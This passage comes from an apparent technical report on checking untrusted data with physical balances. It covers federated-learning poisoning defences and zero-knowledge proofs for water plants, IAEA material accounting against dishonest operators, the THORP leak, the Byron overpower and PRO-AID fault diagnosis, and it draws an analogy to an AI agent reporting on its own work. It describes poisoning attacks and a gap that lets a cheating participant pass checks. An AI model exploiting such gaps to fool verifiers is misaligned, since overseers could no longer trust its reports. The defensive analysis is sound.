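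where each term is the share of readings flagged during the targeted attacks. With simple averaging, the rule brought that share back up from 13.3% to 18.6%, against 19.8% for the honest plants. This gives 1 − 1.2/6.5, or 82%.

The table gives results for five ways of combining updates, with nine physical rules. The losses are averages over the runs in which poisoning had a measurable effect.

| How the coordinator combines updates | Poisoned updates accepted without the rule | Loss in readings flagged | Damage removed by the rule |
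|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 100% | 11.7 points | 82% |
| Median of each parameter | 100% | 6.2 points | 68% |
| Average after shrinking large updates | 100% | 8.2 points | 92% |
| Average without the highest and lowest fifth | 34% | 7.0 points | 77% |
| FLTrust (compares updates with one from the coordinator's own clean data) | 22% | 2.2 points | 63% |

Across the five methods combined, the rule removed 78% of the damage (95% interval: 57% to 97%). The interval is wide because there were only 20 runs per method, and the poison did little in many of them. The rule brought no reliable benefit with a sixth method, FoolsGold, which penalizes plants whose updates stay suspiciously alike.

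The simulated attackers knew the rules, and data adjusted to fit the relations can pass. But the adjustment also distorts the recorded attack, so the detector learns less from it. This effect alone removed 55% of the damage. Rejecting the batches that still had too many failed rows brought the total to 78%.

Rejection helps more when the rules cover the plant better. With nine rules, the coordinator excluded an average of 1.1 of the three bad plants. With five, it excluded an average of 0.5, and the improvement over adjustment alone was small enough to be due to chance. The results are also fairly sensitive to the 1% limit. A limit of 0.5% would have rejected one honest batch, and a limit of 2% or more excluded none of the bad plants in the runs where poisoning mattered.

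The detector behind all these percentages is weak. Even without poisoned data, it flagged only about a fifth of the readings in the targeted attacks, so the rule mostly preserves a modest ability to detect them.

### A boiler and turbine testbed

Nijsse and colleagues also tried the method on HAI, where they expected it to fail. *HAI 1.0*, by Shin, Lee and colleagues, describes this testbed as a turbine, a boiler and a water treatment system joined by a simulator. The software found no pump or valve rules there and only three weak balances, so the admission rule accepted every batch, including fabricated ones.

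The immediate cause was the recording. Pumps and valves almost never switched on or off during it, so the software could not learn their normal flows by comparing the two states, and no tank in the recording filled and emptied in the required way. In addition, Yun (2021), one of the testbed's developers, writes that the simulator was meant to make the signals more correlated, not to simulate precisely. A relation mined from such data may therefore reflect the simulator's design rather than a law of physics.

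A boiler conserves mass and energy, but the software searches only for relations in which readings add up with fixed weights, and the heat that water carries depends on its flow multiplied by its temperature. The negative result is therefore stronger evidence against this way of finding relations than against balances in boilers. Nijsse and colleagues limit their method more narrowly, to hydraulic and other mass-conserving processes.

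An operator can at least detect the failure beforehand by running the software on a clean record. If the software produces three poor equations, the admission rule will offer no protection.

### Proving compliance without showing the readings

The rule seems to defeat the purpose of federated learning, because the plants must hand over their data if the coordinator is to check the readings. Each plant could check its own readings instead, but a dishonest plant could lie.

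A zero-knowledge proof avoids this choice. It is a piece of data that convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. As Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, explain, a sound system of this kind also gives a false statement only a negligible chance of being accepted. In the water study, it works as follows:

1. The plant computes a 32-byte code from a batch of 1,024 rows and sends it to the coordinator. Changing any row would change the code, so the plant is now committed to that batch.
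2. When all the plants have committed, the coordinator announces a random number, which determines 32 rows to check.
3. The plant's computer produces a proof that these rows belong to the committed batch and that at most one of them breaks a relation. The calculation also uses the row before each selected one, because a tank balance needs the change in level.
4. The coordinator verifies the proof without seeing any readings. If the proof fails, it leaves that plant out of the round.

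The proof is 806 bytes. Producing it took 12 seconds and 3.8 gigabytes of memory on a computer with an Apple M3 Pro chip, and verifying it took 0.29 seconds. The proof and the code together add about 0.2% to what the plant already uploads. These requirements would not be an obstacle for most utilities.

Checking 32 rows is less strict than checking them all, however. If a share p of the rows break a relation, the batch passes with a probability of about

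(1 − p)³² + 32p(1 − p)³¹.

The poisoned and fabricated batches in the benchmark, in which 21% to 23% of the rows failed, have well under a 1% chance of passing, and the detection rate in the team's own simulation was 99.8%. But a batch with 5% of its rows failing, five times the limit, would still pass about half the time. Checking more rows would make such a batch less likely to pass but would take more computing time, which nearly doubled when the team went from 16 rows to 32.

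Honest batches passed 98.5% of the time. With ten plants and 25 rounds, the coordinator would wrongly leave out about four updates, which should do little harm.

The proof also lets the coordinator see that a test failed, but not why. It still reveals some information about the plant, because the coordinator knows the relations being tested. For instance, the coefficient in a tank balance depends on the tank's area, so anyone who has the equation can work out the tank's size. CISA and its partners count such engineering details among the data most worth protecting.

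### The missing link between batch and update

The proof covers a batch of readings, but the protocol doesn't establish that the update the coordinator adds to the shared model came from that batch. A plant could commit to genuine readings, pass the check and train on other data. Nijsse and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call their system a feasibility demonstration. Until someone closes the gap, the protocol protects mainly against plants that follow the procedure with bad data, such as one with an undetected intruder, and much less against plants that deliberately cheat.

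Other researchers have proposed ways to supply the link. *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025) suggests that participants commit to their data and then prove they trained on it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that a model came from a declared training program and a committed dataset.

The main difficulty is the amount of computation, because the proof has to cover every training step. Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen, an earlier system, needs about 15 minutes to prove one step for a network with 10 million parameters. A plant in the water study takes about 74 steps in each round, which would take about 18 hours to prove at that rate. The water detector is far smaller than Kaizen's network, so its proving time should be lower, but Nijsse and colleagues did not attempt such a proof.

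Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by instead proving how well a model performs on test data that an auditor chooses after the model is fixed. Poisoning barely changed the detector's overall score, so this would be a weak defence here unless the auditor happened to test the right attack.

A less demanding option is to pick some rounds at random, have the plants reveal their batches and repeat the training. This would deter cheating but expose some of the readings. For now, Nijsse and colleagues rely on careful methods of combining updates. These methods are needed anyway, because a plant can also train on honest data and then tamper with the update, which the admission rule never detected in their tests. FLTrust did best overall, holding the loss to 2 points or less against both poisoned data and tampered updates in a smaller set of runs. However, it requires the coordinator to have its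 own clean, representative plant data, which utilities are reluctant to share.

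## Accounting for nuclear material when the operator may lie

The screening rule for water plants mainly guards against bad data from honest operators, but international nuclear safeguards have to work even if the operator is cheating. A country with civil nuclear plants reports how much uranium and plutonium it holds, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that none of it has gone towards weapons. The accounts therefore come from the party under suspicion, as they would if an AI agent reported on its own work.

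### The material balance

The operator divides a plant into areas and records all the nuclear material that enters or leaves each one. From time to time, staff also measure everything inside. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines the residual of this balance as material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The first three terms give the book inventory, the amount that should be there according to the records. The closing stock is the amount staff find. A positive MUF is an apparent loss, and a negative one is an apparent gain.

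Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg. The book inventory is 120 kg, but staff measure only 112 kg, so the MUF is 8 kg. If the combined standard error of all the measurements is 3 kg, that loss is 2.7 standard errors. Measurement error alone would produce an apparent loss that large about one time in 260, so the operator should investigate. The cause could be theft, a mistake in a shipping record, or plutonium stuck inside the pipes.

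The tolerance depends on the form of the material. Staff can count fuel assemblies, so their MUF should be exactly zero, and any other value points to a problem such as an accounting mistake. With powders and liquids, some discrepancy is normal. The books must also allow for the plutonium that reactors create and for its later decay. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of 14.35 years, so a store loses almost 5% of that isotope each year even if nobody touches it.

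Sellafield, the site in north-west England where Britain separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel, shows how much a real balance can vary. A government answer in Hansard's *HC Deb 11 January 1994 vol 235 cc186-7W* (1994) gives ten annual figures for plutonium, from 1982–83 to 1991–92. Six were apparent gains and four apparent losses, with a net gain of 18.8 kg. Plutonium cannot appear from nowhere, so errors must explain the net gain. The largest loss, 11.5 kg in 1990–91, came just before a gain of 9.8 kg. Staff may have measured too little plutonium at the end of 1990–91, which would create an apparent loss that year and an apparent gain the next, because the next year's balance would start from a figure that was too low.

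### When the operator supplies every number

A MUF of zero proves little if the operator supplied every number. If 8 kg is missing from the plant in the example and the operator reports a closing stock of 120 kg instead of 112 kg, the MUF is still zero.

Staff at nuclear plants have falsified records, although the best-known case at Sellafield involved quality checks, not plutonium accounts. *Endless Trouble* (Forwood, MacKerron and Walker, 2019) describes how Japan rejected a shipment of fuel in 1999 after it emerged that workers at a Sellafield plant had falsified the fuel's quality data. The plant closed permanently the following year, and the fuel went back to Britain in 2002.

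Inspectors therefore make their own measurements:

1. The operator gives them a list of every item and its declared content.
2. They group similar items together, such as cans of the same powder.
3. They choose items at random from each group and measure them. They may weigh an item, measure its radiation or send a sample to the IAEA's laboratory.
4. They compare their results with the declared values and scale up the difference to the whole group.

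The result of the last step is the operator-inspector difference, usually written as D. For one group of N items, it is

D = N × average of (declared value − inspectors' value).

Suppose the operator declares 60 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, or 120 kg in total. The inspectors measure 15 cans and find an average of 0.133 kg less than declared. D is then 60 × 0.133, or 8 kg, which suggests that the true closing stock is 112 kg.

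Inspectors can do the same for the other terms in the balance. They add the differences for opening stock and receipts, subtract those for shipments and closing stock, and get a total D for the plant. Their own estimate of the material unaccounted for is then

inspectors' MUF = operator's MUF − D.

In the example, only the closing stock is wrong, so the total D is −8 kg. The operator's MUF is zero, but the inspectors' MUF is 8 kg. D also includes measurement error. For example, an inspector's instrument that reads 1% low would produce a difference of 1.2 kg across the 60 cans. Inspectors therefore compare D with its standard error before drawing any conclusion.

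The size of the sample matters most when the loss is concentrated in a few items. If four of the 60 cans are empty, a random sample of 15 has a 69% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 30 has a 94% chance. If the same loss is spread evenly over all 60 cans, any sample will include affected cans, but the instrument has to detect a shortfall of about 7% in each. Inspectors therefore combine quick tests on many items with precise analysis of a few.

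The operator also has to declare the contents before learning which items the inspectors will measure, just as the water plants had to commit to their data before the coordinator chose which rows to check. Surprise visits work in a similar way, because the operator can't prepare for a date it doesn't know.

Measuring everything again at each visit would take too long, so inspectors seal containers they have already checked and use cameras to watch storage areas and exits between visits. An intact seal indicates that nobody has opened the container, so the earlier measurement still applies. Like a signature on a log, the seal does not correct any error in the original record. At a reactor that runs for more than a year between refuellings, the IAEA relies on a seal on the core and checks the fuel inside when the core is next open.

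The inspectors' instruments must also be independent of the operator's, just as Xia's smart meters were independent of the solar telemetry. The IAEA can test the operator's equipment by supplying samples of known content and watching staff measure them.

Records from other plants provide further evidence. When material moves between plants, both the sender and the receiver record the amount. If the sender records 100 kg and the receiver measures 95 kg, the shipper-receiver difference is 5 kg. The IAEA also matches shipments that one country reports against receipts that another reports. To hide a loss from this check, the two parties would have to report matching false figures.

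### Loss of sensitivity with throughput

The IAEA defines a serious loss in terms of the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. The agency's inspection goal for a plant is to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted one significant quantity or more during the balance period.

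At a large plant, normal measurement error can be much bigger than that. The IAEA's glossary lists the standard error expected when a plant closes its material balance, as a percentage of the material involved, from 0.2% for uranium enrichment to 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 25% for a separate waste store. The percentage stays roughly the same as a plant grows, so the error in kilograms grows with throughput, while the significant quantity stays at 8 kg.

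THORP, the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield, illustrates the problem. According to Forwood and colleagues, its owners planned to process 1,000 tonnes of spent fuel a year in its first decade. Livens and Bodel, in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, state that spent fuel is about 1% plutonium, so this would have been about 10,000 kg of plutonium a year. The plant never reached that average. Over its working life, from 1994 to 2018, it was expected to recover about 56 tonnes of plutonium, or roughly 2,300 kg a year.

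The table assumes normally distributed errors with a standard error of 1%, and a tolerance that gives each balance a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Plutonium covered by one balance | Standard error | Chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg | Loss detected 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 kg | 2.4 kg | 95% | 8 kg |
| 800 kg | 8 kg | 26% | 26 kg |
| 2,300 kg (THORP's average year) | 23 kg | 10% | 76 kg |
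| 10,000 kg (THORP's planned year) | 100 kg | 6% | 330 kg |

Critics of reprocessing use this kind of arithmetic to argue that inspectors cannot safeguard a large plant by accounting alone. At THORP's planned throughput, the loss of a significant quantity would be barely more likely to set off an alarm than no loss. Inspectors could reliably detect only a loss of about 41 significant quantities or more. These figures depend on the fuel and the measurements. If the fuel were 0.7% plutonium, the standard error would fall to 70 kg, which is still almost nine significant quantities.

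Even a very accurate annual balance could expose a loss of plutonium months too late. The IAEA estimates that it would take one to three weeks to turn pure plutonium compounds into finished metal components for a weapon.

### More frequent balances, process monitoring and containment

One reply to the critics is to close the balance more often. If the planned THORP had closed its balance every month, each balance would have covered about 830 kg, with a standard error of 8.3 kg. The chance of detecting an 8 kg loss within one month would have risen from 6% to about 25%, and the alarm would have come sooner. But with a 5% false-alarm rate for each balance, the plant would have had a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year.

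Monthly balances help less against a slow loss. If 8 kg disappeared evenly over the year, each balance would be off by only 0.67 kg. Inspectors can add the monthly results to get a cumulative MUF, which would have a standard error of about 29 kg if the monthly errors were independent. If the errors all came from one badly calibrated scale, the standard error would be 100 kg, the same as for an annual balance.

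These figures also leave out the error in measuring what is inside the plant, which does not shrink when the period gets shorter. THORP had to shut down for a full stocktake. *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield* (Burrows, Phillips and Milliken, 2006) reports that the plant did this at least every six months, and typically after each campaign, which processed one customer's fuel. To keep each balance down to 240 kg at the planned throughput, THORP would have needed a stocktake about every nine days.

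More accurate measurements would also help, and the IAEA regularly updates its targets for the accuracy a good laboratory should achieve. The 1% figure dates from the 1970s, so a modern plant might do better. But even a 0.1% error would be 10 kg at a throughput of 10,000 kg.

Process monitoring follows the plant while it runs, so it provides evidence more often than stocktakes do. If 10 cubic metres of liquid leaves one tank and only 9 reaches the next, the discrepancy can appear within hours. THORP's control system already tracked the levels in the sending and receiving tanks. Inspectors can use such data to check the accounts, although a suspicious inspector would want independent instruments at the most important points. Burrows and colleagues report that inspectors from the IAEA and its European counterpart, Euratom, were continuously present at THORP and had their own instruments, sampling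 and analysis.

The third reply is containment. At a reprocessing plant, much of the plutonium is behind thick shielding and can leave by only a few routes. Cameras, seals and radiation detectors on those routes can reveal a removal too small to show in the balance. They do not measure how much plutonium is in a tank, so they can only supplement the accounts.

These replies make a good case that the whole system is more sensitive than the annual balance, but they don't refute the critics' narrower point that the balance alone cannot reliably detect the loss of 8 kg at a plant of this size.

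### The THORP leak

In 2005, THORP's accounts showed a much larger loss, but staff were slow to believe them. A pipe had broken inside a sealed, shielded cell, spilling 83,000 litres of nitric acid containing dissolved fuel onto the floor. Human Factors 101's *THORP (Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant)* summarizes the 2007 report by the regulator, Britain's Health and Safety Executive. The regulator reported that the liquid contained about 22 tonnes of nuclear fuel, including around 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities.

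The broken pipe led to one of the two accountancy tanks, where staff weighed and sampled the dissolved fuel to measure how much uranium and plutonium it contained. These measurements were the starting point for all the later accounts at THORP. Liquid that escaped before reaching the tank therefore never entered those accounts, and later balances could still close.

One check did cover the pipe. Before dissolving the fuel, staff calculated its uranium and plutonium content from the records of the reactor that had used it. They then compared the result with the amount measured in the accountancy tanks. The gap, called the shipper-receiver difference, normally stayed within ±0.45%.

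Nuclear Engineering International's detailed timeline, based on the operator's own board of inquiry, lists three affected campaigns: A (July to August 2004), B (September 2004 to January 2005) and C (January to February 2005).

| Date | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | Campaign A shows a difference of 0.59% | Staff do not consider it significant |
| 17 March 2005 | Campaign B shows 3%, and an independent check confirms it | Staff suspect a calculation error, and work continues |
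| 22 March | Early figures for campaign C show no significant loss, but a recheck of campaign A still looks unusual | Staff speed up the final calculations, and work continues |
| 13–14 April | Final figures are 3.9% for campaign A and 9% for campaign C | Managers request a camera inspection on 15 April |
| 18 April | A mass balance confirms the loss of about 19 tonnes of uranium | The inspection, planned for the previous weekend, has not yet taken place |
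| 19–20 April | The camera shows liquid on the cell floor | The plant is shut down |

The leak probably began around July 2004 and became much worse on 15 January 2005. At first, the difference was only slightly outside the tolerance, so the staff's failure to react is understandable. The delay after 17 March is harder to defend. Finding the liquid took almost five more weeks, even though the 3% difference was more than six times the normal limit and a second calculation had already confirmed it.

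The accounts themselves caused part of the delay. Livens and Bodel note that the figures could take more than a month to produce after a campaign, and that they were meant to meet non-proliferation commitments, not to monitor the plant. The early result for campaign C was also misleading. It suggested that the problem was limited to campaign B, which made a calculation error seem more likely, but the final figure for campaign C was the worst of the three.

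The main reason was that staff did not believe the plant could leak. They regarded THORP as new and built to a very high standard, so they assumed such a large discrepancy had to be a paperwork error. The regulator found no sign that staff had considered a leak a credible explanation, even when the accounts pointed to a problem. Operational managers did not learn how worried the accountants were until three campaigns in a row had shown high differences. The people responsible for arranging the camera inspection did not know the reason for it, and put it off because they thought it was too much work for the weekend shift.

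Other evidence could have settled the question much earlier. The floor of the cell had sumps, low points where leaked liquid would collect. A sample from one of them on 28 August 2004 contained 50 grams of uranium per litre, which should have been impossible without a significant leak. A computer link was down, so the laboratory faxed the result, and nobody entered it into the system until after the leak was discovered. Samples in November and February also contained uranium, but the board found no evidence that anyone acted on them.

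The level gauge in the sump should have raised the alarm first, but it gave a normal reading even after the liquid had built up. The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) attributes this to an incorrect air supply to the gauge, while Livens and Bodel attribute it to a stuck float. Staff had already learned to ignore the gauge, which had been in low-level alarm 85% of the time since 2000. The safety case treated only high levels as important.

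According to Burrows and colleagues, the control system's records also showed a growing gap between the amount of liquid sent to the accountancy tank and the amount that arrived. Operators did not routinely check these records. The gap would have been noticeable only after the leak became large, but still about two months before the first clear warning from the accounts.

Efforts to improve the accounts had also helped break the pipe. The accountancy tanks hung from the cell roof so that staff could weigh them precisely. From 1996, operators stirred the tanks for longer, and when they were only partly full, to see whether this made the measurements more accurate. The extra movement strained the pipe until it failed from metal fatigue. Blocks that would have limited the movement had been left out because of concerns about earthquakes.

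The shielded cell contained all the liquid, nobody was hurt, and the operator recovered the material by June 2005. In 2006, the company pleaded guilty to three offences and was fined £500,000. According to published reports of the incident, the operator's own safeguards staff noticed the discrepancy, not the international inspectors. The case shows that a balance can detect a loss that other instruments have missed, and that people may explain away a correct alarm. It doesn't test whether safeguards can catch a dishonest operator, because no one had falsified the accounts.

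### Later scrutiny of British nuclear accounts

The European Commission's *Decision 2006/626* (2006) formally warned Sellafield's operator that its accounting and reporting procedures, including those at THORP, broke the Euratom rules. It made no finding that anyone had lost or diverted material. The environmental news site edie reports that nearly 30 kg of plutonium at the site was unaccounted for in February 2005, but that this did not directly prompt the warning.

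A Commission spokesman quoted in the Irish Times' *Sellafield told its accounting 'not good'* gave three reasons: the accounts were out of date, the operator had changed technical features without telling the Commission, and inspectors could not do their work properly. These are serious faults in a system that assumes the operator may be dishonest, because the inspectors' measurements are useful only if they have access to the plant and know its layout.

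Britain's present regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), still finds weaknesses in how plants measure their material. ONR's *Springfields Works inspection ID 54106* (2025) covers an unplanned inspection of a fuel factory near Preston. ONR rated the site green in eight areas, including its accounting records and reports, but amber for its measurement programme and its overall accountancy and control.

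ONR returned to the site to look at how staff evaluate the material balance. ONR's *Springfields Works inspection ID 54195* (2026) lists the IAEA's 2022 glossary and its 2022 target values for measurement uncertainty among its standards, so ONR was still using both as references in February 2026.

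## Heat and flow balances in nuclear power plants

Operators of a nuclear power station use a heat balance to work out how much power the reactor is producing. Neutron detectors respond faster, but staff set them to agree with the heat balance, as a committee member explained at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards 514th Meeting* (2004). An error in the balance therefore carries over to the detectors' readings, so they can't serve as an independent check on it.

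### Calculating reactor power

In a pressurized water reactor, hot water from the core boils a separate stream, called feedwater, and the steam drives a turbine. The heat that this stream gains equals its mass flow times its rise in enthalpy, which is the energy per kilogram of water or steam. Engineers then allow for heat losses and for the heat that the pumps add:

reactor power = feedwater flow × (steam enthalpy − feedwater enthalpy) + losses − pump heat.

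Engineers know this equation from the plant's design, so they don't have to infer it from recorded data, a method that failed on the boiler and turbine testbed.

*Byron Station, Unit 1, Licensed Thermal Power Limit Verification* (Jury, 2003) gives design values for a reactor in Illinois equivalent to 2,019 kilograms of feedwater a second, entering at 229 °C and leaving as steam at 71 bar. In steam tables, the enthalpy is about 988 kilojoules per kilogram for the feedwater and 2,771 for the steam, a rise of 1,783. Multiplying this rise by the flow gives 3,600 MW of heat. The licensed limit is 3,586.6 MW, and pump heat could account for the small difference.

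If the flow meter reads 1% low, the calculated power is also 1% low, a difference of 36 MW. Operators who then raise the power until the display returns to 100% will be running the reactor at 101%. Errors in other measurements matter less. A 1 °C error in feedwater temperature changes the calculated power by about 0.3%, and a 1% error in steam pressure changes it by less than 0.1%. NRC staff told the committee that feedwater flow contributes about 80% of the uncertainty in calculated power.

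### The overpower at Byron and Braidwood

The energy company Exelon ran two reactors at Byron and two of the same design at Braidwood. It measured feedwater flow from the drop in pressure across venturis, which are narrowed sections of pipe. Deposits can make a venturi read too high, so operators run the reactor below its limit and lose output.

To recover that output, Exelon clamped ultrasonic meters to the pipes. Each meter sends sound across the pipe at two points and measures how long swirls in the water take to travel between them. Staff divided the ultrasonic flow by the venturi flow to get a correction factor, and the power calculation multiplied the venturi reading by it. At Byron 1, the factor averaged 0.976 after a 5% increase in licensed power in 2001. This lowered the calculated flow by 2.4%, and operators raised the power to compensate.

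Kuczynski (2004) reports in *Licensed Maximum Power Level Exceeded* that a radioactive tracer test confirmed the venturis' accuracy. Byron 1 had exceeded its licensed power limit by up to 2.62%, or 94 MW of heat, and Byron 2 by up to 1.88%, possibly since May 2000. Safety analyses at the higher power still met their acceptance criteria.

The correction factor was large enough to suggest a problem. Jury put the uncertainty of the ultrasonic meter at 0.69% and that of the venturi at 1.07%. If their errors were independent, the two should have agreed within about 1.3% in 95% of cases, but they differed by 2.4%. Deposits in the venturi could have explained the gap, but since 1999 staff had seen no change in the factor that they could attribute to a change in deposits.

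### The other evidence

Several other readings suggested that Byron 1 was producing too much power:

- **Electrical output.** All four units had produced nearly the same output before the corrections. With the corrections in use, Byron 1 produced 12.9 MW more than Braidwood 1, and 16.0 MW more after both increased their licensed power.
- **Pump flows.** In May 2002, the power calculation showed a feedwater flow of 2,033 kilograms a second. The feedwater pumps showed 2,053, and the two sets of pumps supplying them showed a total of 2,115. In the design, all three figures were within 0.1% of each other.
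- **Turbine valves.** In May 2001, the valves that admit steam to the turbine were fully open when the calculated power was only 98.3%.

The fuel also ran down sooner than expected. Operators gradually remove boron, which absorbs neutrons, from the reactor's water, and once none is left, the reactor can no longer hold full power. The table shows how much boron, in parts per million (ppm), the design model predicted would remain at that point. Each 10 ppm represents about three days at full power.

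| Unit | Reduction in calculated flow | Last cycle before the ultrasonic meters | First full cycle with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byron 1 | 2.4% | 15 ppm | 50 ppm |
| Byron 2 | 1.8% | 20 ppm | 60 ppm |
| Braidwood 1 | 0.8% | 10 ppm | 25 ppm |
| Braidwood 2 | 1.1% | 10 ppm | 10 ppm |

The 35 ppm increase at Byron 1 represents about ten days, or roughly 2% of an 18-month fuel cycle, which is close to the size of the overpower.

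In Jury's letter, a reply to a query from the NRC, Exelon nevertheless concluded that Byron 1 was within its limit. Exelon argued that a unit with a higher electrical output should also have higher flows and pressures, so it used two signs of excess power to explain each other. It also noted that 50 ppm was within the other units' range of 10 to 60 ppm. But the 60 ppm came from Byron 2, which was using the same meters and was also over its limit.

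### Three years to a power cut

Concerns among Exelon's staff had already delayed the use of the meters at Byron by a year, according to Dyer's *Communication Plan for Bulletin 2004-xx*. Exelon's *Byron Station Thermal Power Measurement* (2003) lists repeated investigations of the discrepancies. In February 2002, an internal review identified the unusual fuel use, and Byron stopped applying the corrections. It restored them after fuel specialists decided that the figures were within the predicted range. A further review in March 2002 found that the meters were working as designed.

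A branch of the NRC's staff concluded on 13 January 2003 that the plants were over their limits, according to the NRC's *Ultrasonic Flow Meter (UFM) Assessment*. Power reductions began seven months later, on 28 August, more than three years after Byron started using the meters. Dyer explains that it was hard to be sure the ultrasonic meters were wrong because they were meant to be the more accurate ones.

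A mass balance finally led Exelon to act. Feedwater passes through a common pipe and then divides into four lines, one for each steam generator. In August 2003, the ultrasonic flow reading on Byron 1's common pipe differed from the sum of the flows in the four lines by 1.572%, more than twice the allowed 0.70%. Exelon cut electrical output by 32 MW at Byron 1, 22 MW at Byron 2 and 11 MW at Braidwood 2. It left output at Braidwood 1 unchanged because the flows there had balanced.

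But all the meters in this balance were of the same type. Exelon first assumed that the common-pipe meter was accurate, which implied an overpower of 1.6% at Byron 1. The tracer test showed that this meter also read low, so the estimate rose to 2.62%. The close agreement at Braidwood 1 was also misleading, since Exelon later took that unit's meters out of service as well, and Dyer lists all four units as having exceeded their limits.

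Exelon initially blamed noise from pressure pulses in the pipes. Kuczynski calls that explanation incomplete, given the tracer test. Kuczynski also faults staff for not questioning the readings enough and for not using a diagnostic tool that could have revealed the noise.

Other companies' plants had the same problem. Thirty US reactors were using this type of meter, according to the NRC's *Morning Report for March 4, 2004*. By June 2007, the NRC had linked the meter to overpower at six plants, and its staff planned to withdraw approval of it.

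Engineers can also analyse all the evidence together through data validation and reconciliation, which fits a plant's readings to its heat and flow balances, much as state estimation does for a power grid. The NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* covers an Electric Power Research Institute proposal to use the method to assess measurement uncertainty. At Byron, fitting all the readings together could have made it harder to explain away each discrepancy separately.

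### How PRO-AID finds a faulty sensor

PRO-AID, a diagnostic tool from Argonne National Laboratory, compares many overlapping balances to identify the sensor at fault. A bad sensor disturbs only the balances that depend on it. PRO-AID stores the pattern of residuals that each possible fault should produce and looks for the one that matches the observed residuals.

A virtual sensor calculates a temperature or flow from other readings and the conservation laws. It can stand in for a missing instrument or replace a real one in a balance, but it is only as reliable as the readings it uses.

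*Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) tested PRO-AID on a molten-sodium loop at Argonne that has no nuclear core. In the loop's heat exchanger, hot sodium on its way to a purifier warms the cooled sodium coming back. If the two flows are equal and no heat escapes, the hot stream should cool by about as many degrees as the cold stream warms. Suppose the hot stream cools from 350 to 250 °C while the cold stream warms from 200 to 300 °C. If the sensor at the hot stream's outlet reads 10 °C too high, the hot stream will appear to cool by only 90 degrees while the cold stream warms by 100.

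The loop's operators added that error to the hot-outlet thermocouple, TC 117. PRO-AID detected five non-zero residuals about a minute later, once it could rule out ordinary noise.

| Residual | Thermocouples used |
|---|---|
| R1, heat balance | 114, 116, 117, 119 |
| R2, heat transfer | 114, 116, 117, 119 |
| R3, heat transfer | 116, 117, 119 |
| R5, heat transfer | 114, 116, 117 |
| R6, heat transfer | 114, 117, 119 |

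R3, R5 and R6 each replace one thermocouple with a virtual sensor. All three still failed, so none of the replaced thermocouples could have caused every failure. TC 117 is the only thermocouple used in all five.

A flow meter also appears in all five, so this comparison alone does not rule out a faulty flow meter. R4 did not become active, and the sequence suggests that it replaces TC 117. A faulty flow meter should have disturbed R4 too, so the thermocouple is the better explanation.

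OpenAI's GPT-4 then explained the diagnosis to the operator, naming the correct sensor and listing the residuals involved. An operator could check all of this against PRO-AID's stored relations. The experiment shows the method working on real equipment, but only for one large error in one sensor, so it does not establish how often PRO-AID would miss a smaller error or raise a false alarm.

### Learned detectors on simulated attacks

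Another Argonne team used recordings from the same loop to test learned detectors. In *A Comprehensive AI-Driven Cybersecurity Framework for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control Systems*, Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025) chose 214 of the loop's roughly 11,900 data points and altered the recordings to simulate 12 types of attack, each at five strengths. The attacks ranged from a slow drift in one sensor to coordinated changes across several simulated sites.

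They scored four detectors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector rates a random moment during an attack as more suspicious than a random normal moment. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Change-point detection (looks for sudden statistical shifts) | 0.785 |
| Neural network that forecasts the next reading | 0.636 |
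| Check on the usual relationships between sensors | 0.621 |
| Autoencoder | 0.580 |

The average score across detectors ranged from 0.592 to 0.739, depending on the type of attack. Coordinated changes across sites were the easiest to detect, and a loss of precision in the readings was the hardest. Change-point detection sometimes did worse than guessing on the loss of precision, because it flags extra variation and the altered readings seemed steadier than the real ones. An alarm for unusually low variation might help.

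These scores are too low for a detector to raise alarms on its own. With a reading every 30 seconds, even a 5% false-alarm rate would produce 144 false alarms a day. Stronger attacks were not consistently easier to detect. Blakely and colleagues suggest that the five attack strengths they tested were too similar, and they consider the scores a lower bound because they did little to tune the models.

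### PRO-AID on altered recordings

Blakely and colleagues proposed PRO-AID as a complement to the learned detectors. They tested it on one scenario at one strength rather than on the full set of attacks, so it has no AUC to compare with those of the learned detectors.

The single-sensor example added noise and a constant 5 °C to the recorded readings from TC 117. The temperature differences across the heat exchanger then no longer matched its expected behaviour. A second clue was that a heater on the same pipe stayed on even though the altered temperature was above the 250 °C set point.

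The heater clue depends on the team having changed the temperature reading after the real heater had responded to the true temperature. If the controller had received the false reading, it would probably have turned the heater off, and the contradiction would have disappeared.

This also weakens the proposed method for telling an attack from a fault. The argument is that a controller will respond consistently to a faulty sensor's reading but not to a falsified one. That works if an intruder alters only what the operators see, but not if the controller receives the same false data. The heat balance cannot distinguish the two either, since a constant error of 5 °C affects it in the same way whether wear or an intruder caused the error.

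In a second example, the team altered two thermocouples together, and the result of the temperature-difference check barely changed. The reported temperature was still inconsistent with the heater's operation. Blakely and colleagues expected virtual sensors and other balances to expose the change too, but gave no detection rate.

The rest of the system is a proposal. A learned detector would first flag unusual data. PRO-AID's results would then help classify the cause as normal operation, a fault or an attack, and the software would recommend a response. Blakely and colleagues also propose controlled attacks on the running loop to test whether the heater clue still appears when the controller itself receives false readings.

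## Motion models for drones and ground vehicles

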